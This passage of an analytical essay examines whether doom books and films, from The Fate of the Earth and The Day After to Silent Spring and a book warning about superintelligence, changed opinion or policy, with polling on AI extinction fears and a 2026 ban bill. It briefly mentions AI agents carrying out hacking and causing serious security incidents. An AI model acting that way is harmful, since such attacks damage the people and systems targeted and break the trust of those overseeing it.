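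The earlier panic about population fits this account. *The Population Bomb* was as alarming as any climate book, yet in 1969 Richard Nixon, a Republican, sent Congress a special message on population growth. In 1984 Ronald Reagan's administration told a UN conference that population growth was neutral in itself. The Republican Party had changed its response to the same warning, partly because of abortion.

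Doom books may still contribute to political division, because opponents can quote their failed forecasts, as critics of climate policy do with Ehrlich's. But most books reach far fewer people, and less often, than party leaders, who reach tens of millions repeatedly.

### Whether AI has become a party issue

Warnings about superintelligence have so far attracted supporters and opponents in both parties. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the threat to human existence. Bannon dislikes the technology companies' hopes of improving on human beings, and Sanders objects to the power of the billionaires who own them, so they can agree on the danger despite their other differences. In October 2025, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed a public statement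 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

People on both the left and the right also dismiss the warnings. JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the doomers' story had been wrong. Both men feared that safety rules would hold American companies back. Many critics on the left, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, think that talk of extinction helps these companies. But The Nation, a left-wing magazine, has published an attack on people who deny the risk.

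Until recently, ordinary voters' views on AI also differed little by party. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The question was broad enough to cover chatbots and lost jobs, so someone could answer "concerned" without having thought about extinction.

Liberals and conservatives have begun to differ in their concern about human extinction. In YouGov's comparison, concern among liberals rose to 61 per cent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly changed. If conservatives started near the 2023 national average of 46 per cent and stayed there, the gap is now about 15 points. That would be slightly larger than the gap between the parties on global warming in 2001 and much smaller than the one in 2010.

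The political gap seems to have widened because liberals became more worried, not because the warnings backfired among conservatives. If alarm drove conservatives away, we would expect them to have become less worried after three years of warnings and a summer of hacking by AI agents, but they didn't. Liberals' worry rose while a Republican administration sided with the AI companies, so some of the rise may reflect distrust of that alliance. It may also reflect the alarming news that everyone read, and polls can't separate the two explanations.

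As of December 2026, Americans' views on AI and extinction differ by ideology, but they don't yet signal which party a person supports. Prominent politicians or commentators on each side still fear superintelligence. YouGov published its comparison before the November elections, so it can't show whether the campaign widened the gap. Liberals and Democrats are also overlapping but not identical groups.

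The gap could still harden if AI starts to decide elections, because party leaders would then have more reason to take opposite sides. They had little reason to do so just before the summer's hacks became known, when very few voters ranked AI among their most important issues. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, the gap is most likely to harden when Democrats such as Sanders dominate the news about AI and Republicans who share their fears get little coverage.

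Campaign money may make a partisan split over AI less likely. In 2025, AI investors and executives set up a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, and the fund said it would support industry-friendly candidates in both parties. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one founded a rival group to support candidates who want stricter rules. In climate politics, by contrast, oil and coal companies gave most of their money to Republicans.

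## Whether warnings have changed policy

A warning can worry people in both parties and achieve nothing if governments ignore it. The nuclear scare of the early 1980s is the best-documented case of frightened citizens putting pressure on a government. Many of the officials have written memoirs or given interviews, and archivists have released their memos. Researchers also surveyed the audience of one film far more thoroughly than anyone has surveyed the readers of a book about extinction or collapse.

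### How *The Fate of the Earth* was received

Jonathan Schell's book first appeared as a series of articles in The New Yorker in February 1982. Americans were already nervous because Ronald Reagan, who had taken office a year earlier, was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and some of his officials talked about surviving or even winning a nuclear war. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a defence official, Thomas Jones, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around," he said, "everyone is going to make it." Time magazine counted some 250 books on nuclear weapons that year, more than ten times as many as a decade before, and attributed the increase largely to the administration.

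Schell's book became the best known. *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021) reports that at one point only Jane Fonda's exercise book outsold it. It also had the support of the nuclear freeze campaign, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign's leader, Randall Forsberg, promoted the book to activists, according to Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War*. Partisan Review (1983) called it "almost instantly a scriptural text" for the peace movement and noted that some protest groups had named themselves after it.

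Schell wanted complete disarmament and an end to national sovereignty, which his readers could do little to bring about. The freeze campaign gave them a smaller, practical goal, which they could support by signing a petition or voting for a freeze resolution in their own state.

Many reviewers admired Schell's book. The New York Times Book Review called it "a work of enormous force" (quoted by Global Governance Forum). *Freeze* (DeLeon 1982) reviewed five books on nuclear weapons for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. DeLeon thought Schell's was probably the most pretentious and the most flawed of the five, but also the most important, because it forced readers to face moral questions that nuclear strategists had long neglected. A German magazine accused Schell of plagiarising Günther Anders, who had made similar arguments in the 1950s, but a court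 cleared Schell. Anders backed the accusation, though he admitted that he hadn't managed to finish Schell's book.

### Whether Schell's sources supported extinction

The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) reviewed Schell's book for Partisan Review and thought it would be a long time before anyone described nuclear war better. But he noted that several of the experts Schell relied on had explicitly denied that such a war could kill everyone.

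Brian Martin, a peace activist trained in science, had read the same research and was puzzled that Schell had drawn such a different conclusion. One of Schell's worst cases was a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States. Martin put the entire Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and doubted that even half could reach its targets. By his estimates, Schell's attack was more than two and a half times as large as anything the Soviet Union could deliver, and it would have left no weapons to use against Europe or China.

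Schell also relied on mid-1970s studies of the ozone layer. Very large nuclear explosions carry nitrogen oxides high enough to destroy ozone. By 1982, however, the United States and the Soviet Union were replacing their largest warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones, which do more damage on the ground but much less in the stratosphere. In Martin's own worst case, the attacks would kill about 500 million people, perhaps several hundred million more would die if farming or the economy broke down, and about 4 billion would survive. He thought this was reason enough to oppose nuclear weapons.

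Reason's *Irresponsible Warnings*, by the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen, attacks Schell's book from the opposite political side to the peace activist, but also objects that the weapons in it are too big. Schell repeatedly described 20-megaton bombs, although the Soviet Union had not tested anything that large for almost 20 years. The objection is probably right, since critics with opposing politics both make it.

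Later research partly supported Schell. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block out much of the sunlight for weeks. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues predicted a "nuclear winter" cold enough to destroy harvests. Smaller warheads don't prevent this, because the cooling depends on how much burns. Researchers still disagree about how large a war it would take, but a 2022 study estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Schell was wrong about the mechanism, and nobody has shown that a nuclear war would cause extinction, but the danger to people far from the explosions now looks much greater than Martin thought.

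Experts on nuclear strategy mostly rejected Schell's remedy. A group at Harvard called his ideas about abolition dangerous and naive, and concluded that learning to live with nuclear weapons was the only hope. Any influence he had on policy probably came through the public.

### From the freeze campaign to the White House

In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, and some polls found that about eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. Reagan's staff took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to argue against it. He recalled in an interview with Wittner, reported in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, that he told everyone in the room and all their deputies to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. In each city they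 had to speak at a college, on drive-time radio, to a civic group and on another talk show. The effort lasted about a year.

Reagan also changed how he talked. In April 1982, about two months after Schell's articles, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The conservative organiser Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. Knoblauch gives four antinuclear books, including Schell's, much of the credit for provoking the White House's response. The documents partly support him. They show that officials were clearly worried, but about the whole movement, which had been growing before Schell's articles appeared.

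Policy changed more slowly than speeches did. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and senators demanded serious arms talks in return for even that number. The House passed a loosely worded freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn, and no freeze took effect. The New Republic puts the two countries' combined arsenals at 64,000 warheads in 1986, four years after the book came out.

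*The End of the Future*, a 1982 article in the London Review of Books, gave Reagan and his colleagues most of the credit for alerting Americans to the danger of nuclear war and described Schell's articles as a considerable inspiration, which seems about right. Western Europe also had enormous protests, mainly because the United States planned to put new missiles there. In November 1981, before Schell's articles appeared, Reagan proposed that both sides do without medium-range missiles in Europe, partly to calm those protesters.

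### The studies of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it. The screenwriter had listed *The Fate of the Earth* among his sources, and the director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties, conservatives called the film propaganda, and psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone.

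The expected panic did not occur. Telephone helplines for distressed viewers received few calls, and Overpeck reports about 1,000 calls to ABC, or one for every 100,000 viewers. He also writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, concluded from the research that the government did not receive a flood of calls or letters.

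Three studies of the film seem to disagree. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. They found no change in views of armaments or nuclear war, but they did find an unexpected rise in support for Reagan, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say that they intended to do something about it. But they also felt more passive, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that they personally could help prevent one. Many of these changes appeared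 both in people who had watched the film and in people who had not.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman studied both the film and the coverage of it. As Fiske describes their results, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. Less-educated viewers reacted most. Other researchers Fiske cites also thought the general fuss had drawn people's attention to the subject more than the film had.

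All three teams can be right, partly because they measured different things. A person may think about nuclear war every day for two weeks without changing her mind about whether to build the MX missile. Fiske lists Schofield and Pavelchak's early reports among more than a dozen that found no effect on policy preferences, which is also what Crossen and colleagues found.

The measured effect also depends on when the survey starts. Suppose 20 per cent of adults were thinking often about nuclear war two weeks before the broadcast. Newspaper stories and arguments about the film raise this to 35 per cent by the afternoon of the broadcast, and the film itself raises it to 38 per cent. Researchers who start their survey that afternoon will find a rise of 3 points, while those who started two weeks earlier will find a rise of 18. Both results would be accurate, but 15 of the 18 points would come from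 the publicity rather than from watching the film.

Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their belief that they could do anything about it, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported changes in both. This disagreement is harder to explain. Fiske was summarising many studies with different questions and samples, while Schofield and Pavelchak followed the same people from an early starting point. Their study may have detected changes that others missed, but it could also have picked up the effect of other news from those weeks.

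There are simpler reasons why the film didn't change views on arms policy. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so few were left to persuade, and the film did not discuss policy. Viewers also interpreted it according to what they already believed. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two families. Both agreed that the film opposed nuclear deterrence, but the family that favoured a freeze thought it would rouse the public, while the other thought it was psychological warfare against Americans.

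The rise in support for Reagan may be partly due to what ABC broadcast immediately after the film. His secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared from his living room and said that the administration also considered nuclear war unacceptable and wanted fewer weapons. This may have reassured frightened viewers. If so, the film gave the government, as well as its opponents, an opportunity to win public support.

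Other frightening programmes had similarly small effects. A 1970 study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* found that it made viewers more anxious but did not change their policy views. According to a conservative think tank's website (EPPC 1987), Crossen's colleague William Adams later surveyed viewers of *Amerika*, a series about a Soviet occupation of the United States. The share who thought military spending was too high fell from 45 to 42 per cent. The share who thought the United Nations was doing a good job rose from 49 to 50 per cent, even though Soviet troops in the series travelled under a UN flag.

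### Nuclear despair

Schofield and Pavelchak's results are puzzling because people felt less able to prevent a war but were more inclined to try. This may be partly because intending to act takes little effort. People did contact antinuclear groups after the film, but mainly to ask for information, and the extra attention faded within several weeks.

People are also frightened in different ways. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) draws on a 1986 study in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman used surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 to separate nuclear concern from nuclear despair. Students high in concern often worried about the risk of nuclear war, while those high in despair thought that nuclear or biological weapons would probably annihilate humanity.

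Students who worried a lot were no more or less likely than others to despair. The worriers tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. The despairing students tended to distrust political institutions and avoid politics, and they were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities. These are only correlations, and unhappy teenagers may expect the worst about everything. But they suggest that an author who wants political action should try to make readers worry often without convincing them that the worst will happen.

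Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with survivalists (people who stored food or built shelters) supports the same conclusion. Both groups thought about nuclear war a lot, but each acted on the part it thought it could influence. The activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, and the survivalists believed the reverse.

Sagan tried to deal with this problem when he announced the nuclear winter theory in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine. He warned readers against the temptation to put the subject out of their minds, and a box headed "Something you can do" invited them to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell finds a striking mismatch between the worst catastrophe in human history and a pair of letters, though the letters were at least addressed to the people who controlled the weapons.

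### Whether *The Day After* changed Reagan

*The Day After* did not change most voters' opinions, but it could still have changed policy by changing President Reagan's. He watched the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". People often quote those words as evidence that the film turned him towards disarmament.

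The same entry says that his reaction was "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He had been saying both things for years. Many people have repeated a story that, after a later summit, the White House sent Meyer a telegram crediting his film. Meyer has since said the telegram is a myth.

The order of events doesn't give the film much room.

| Date | Event |
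|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes eliminating medium-range missiles in Europe |
| April 1982 | He says that nobody can win a nuclear war |
| March 1983 | He announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles |
| October 1983 | He watches *The Day After* |
| November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film; new American missiles arrive in Western Europe |
| January 1984 | He gives a conciliatory speech and says that he supports eliminating all nuclear weapons |
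| November 1985 | He meets the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva |
| December 1987 | They sign a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles |

Reagan had started to change his language before he saw the film, and he still went ahead with the missiles for Europe afterward. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. The best candidate for an effect is Reagan's speech of January 1984, three months after he saw the film. But according to Wittner, Jack Matlock, who wrote the speech, had joined the White House staff some months earlier and heard then that Reagan had decided to negotiate, apparently before he had seen the film.

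Military officers also briefed Reagan that autumn on the actual plan for nuclear war, which he found sobering and which reminded him of the film. In addition, he learned that a NATO exercise in early November had alarmed Soviet commanders, though historians disagree about how close the commanders came to treating it as a real attack. The film may have made the briefing more vivid for him, but his diary does not show what he would have done without the film.

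Wittner credits the 1987 treaty to antinuclear protest, which worked partly through Congress, nervous European governments and Gorbachev. He does not mention the film. He quotes officials who agree that protest mattered. Shultz, for example, recalled that Europeans would not accept the new missiles unless they believed that the negotiations were honest. Some of Reagan's admirers say that his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to give way, but several former Soviet leaders deny this. Gorbachev made the crucial concession in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative. He told colleagues that this would be a response to world opinion. The protesters probably mattered, but the treaty also depended on a Soviet leader who wanted one, and it covered only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads.

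Reagan did act on another film. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan watched *WarGames*, about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, in June 1983, and a few days later asked his top general whether this could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. *WarGames* had raised a narrow question that officials could investigate and act on by themselves, whereas *The Day After* had shown him a danger he already knew about and no new way to reduce it.

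### Four decades of similar answers

Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, going back to 1945, and found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed little. In both 1954 and 1982, people's descriptions of a nuclear war focused more on ruined buildings and general destruction than on injured people. Americans had long favoured mutual limits on nuclear weapons, but they seldom thought about nuclear war and did almost nothing about it. The main change was that they became more pessimistic about their own survival. About 40 per cent rated their chances as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70 per cent in the early 1980s.

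If beliefs hardly moved in four decades, a single book or film can't have transformed them. People's sense of how close war was did change somewhat more. Powell reports that the fear of a coming war peaked in 1982 and was already declining by the time of the film and the nuclear winter campaign. The peak coincided with Schell's book, but also with the talk of winnable wars that made people buy it.

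The unchanged beliefs also don't show that the movement failed. If most Americans had favoured limits all along, the freeze campaign only needed to make politicians afraid of ignoring them, which a fairly small number of activists could do.

In the 1984 election, Reagan's strategist Richard Wirthlin considered the public's fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability", and Reagan adapted his speeches accordingly. His opponent, Walter Mondale, supported a nuclear freeze and briefly employed Schell as a speechwriter. In a draft for him, Schell conceded that "fear alone is no policy" but argued that a policy could begin only with facing the danger. Mondale lost in 49 states. Most voters wanted a freeze, but many evidently cared more about other issues.

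### *Silent Spring* and a remedy one government could enact

The marine biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, also after a series in The New Yorker. She argued that farmers and officials were using DDT and other pesticides so carelessly that they were killing birds and fish and might be harming people. The book opens with a fable about a town where no birds sing. The book is frightening but not quite a doom book, because its main claim is about poisoning, not the end of civilisation.

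The effect of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is easier to trace than that of *The Fate of the Earth*. President Kennedy mentioned Carson's book when reporters asked him about pesticides in August 1962. His science advisers published a report the following May that largely supported her, and they wrote that people had generally been unaware of the danger until her book came out. In 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT in the United States.

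Even the American ban on DDT took ten years, and Carson was not its only cause. American use of DDT had been falling since 1959, partly because insects were becoming resistant to it. Scientists and lawyers challenged its use in court in the late 1960s, and a much larger environmental movement grew around them. Some critics blame Carson for later deaths from malaria, but the ban allowed exports and use against disease, and she had not asked for an end to all pesticides.

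Still, Carson's warning had advantages that Schell's lacked. She named particular chemicals, which one government could restrict without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and farmers had other ways of killing insects. Scientists could count dead birds and, later, watch the populations recover. Opponents of nuclear weapons also had their quickest success where Congress could act alone, by refusing to pay for missiles. The arms treaty with the Soviet Union took until 1987 because both governments had to agree to it. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need the agreement of many more governments.

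### AI since September 2025

Politicians have quickly taken up the danger of superintelligence since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Opponents say it would criminalise today's AI systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, and in early December Sanders called AI a national emergency.

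Like the book's proposal, the bill would prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it. But an American law would not bind laboratories in China, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their hopes in a treaty. Others had also called for a ban, including the thousands of people who signed the public statement of October 2025, so the similarity can't show that the idea for the bill came from the book.

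Officials' own accounts don't settle the matter either. The members of Congress who told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking may just have been polite, and MIRI has not said what they did differently. Sherman had been talking in Congress about machines more intelligent than people for many years, so the book may only have supported a view he already held. Sanders told Gizmodo in July 2025, two months before the book was published, that knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI. Vice President Vance said that spring that he had read *AI 2027*, but he still doubted that the United States could pause if China didn't.

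Private records from the time are usually better evidence than later praise. Reagan's diary shows that *The Day After* depressed him and that he drew a different lesson from it than the freeze campaigners did. No comparable record has become public for anyone who worked on the AI bill.

### Why nobody can isolate the book's share

The act came a year after the book. In the months before the act, AI systems had improved quickly and had caused serious security incidents, and some employees of leading AI companies had resigned or warned the public about extinction. Any of these could have persuaded a politician to do something. The incidents also made the book's argument sound less like science fiction, and the book had given journalists and politicians a way to interpret the incidents.

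When causes work together like this, there may be no single correct answer to how much one of them contributed. Suppose that a bill of this kind had a 2 per cent chance with neither the book nor the incidents, 5 per cent with the book alone, 15 per cent with the incidents alone, and 40 per cent with both. The total rise is 38 points. Someone who adds the book first will credit it with 3 points, or 8 per cent of the rise. Someone who adds it after the incidents will credit it with 25 points, or 66 per cent. Both calculations are correct. The actual case is harder, because nobody knows the four probabilities and there were more than two causes.

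Comparing countries doesn't help much to show whether warnings changed policy, because the news reached all of them at about the same time and campaigners were also briefing politicians in person. In December 2025, for example, more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI had organised the call and had started lobbying them before the book came out.

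Drafts, emails and meeting notes would be more useful. They could show whether the staff who wrote the bill had read the book, whether they started work before the incidents, and whether any of the book's wording ended up in the bill. It may be a long time before anyone can check, since historians learned how hard Reagan's White House had fought the nuclear freeze campaign partly from memos that stayed secret for decades.
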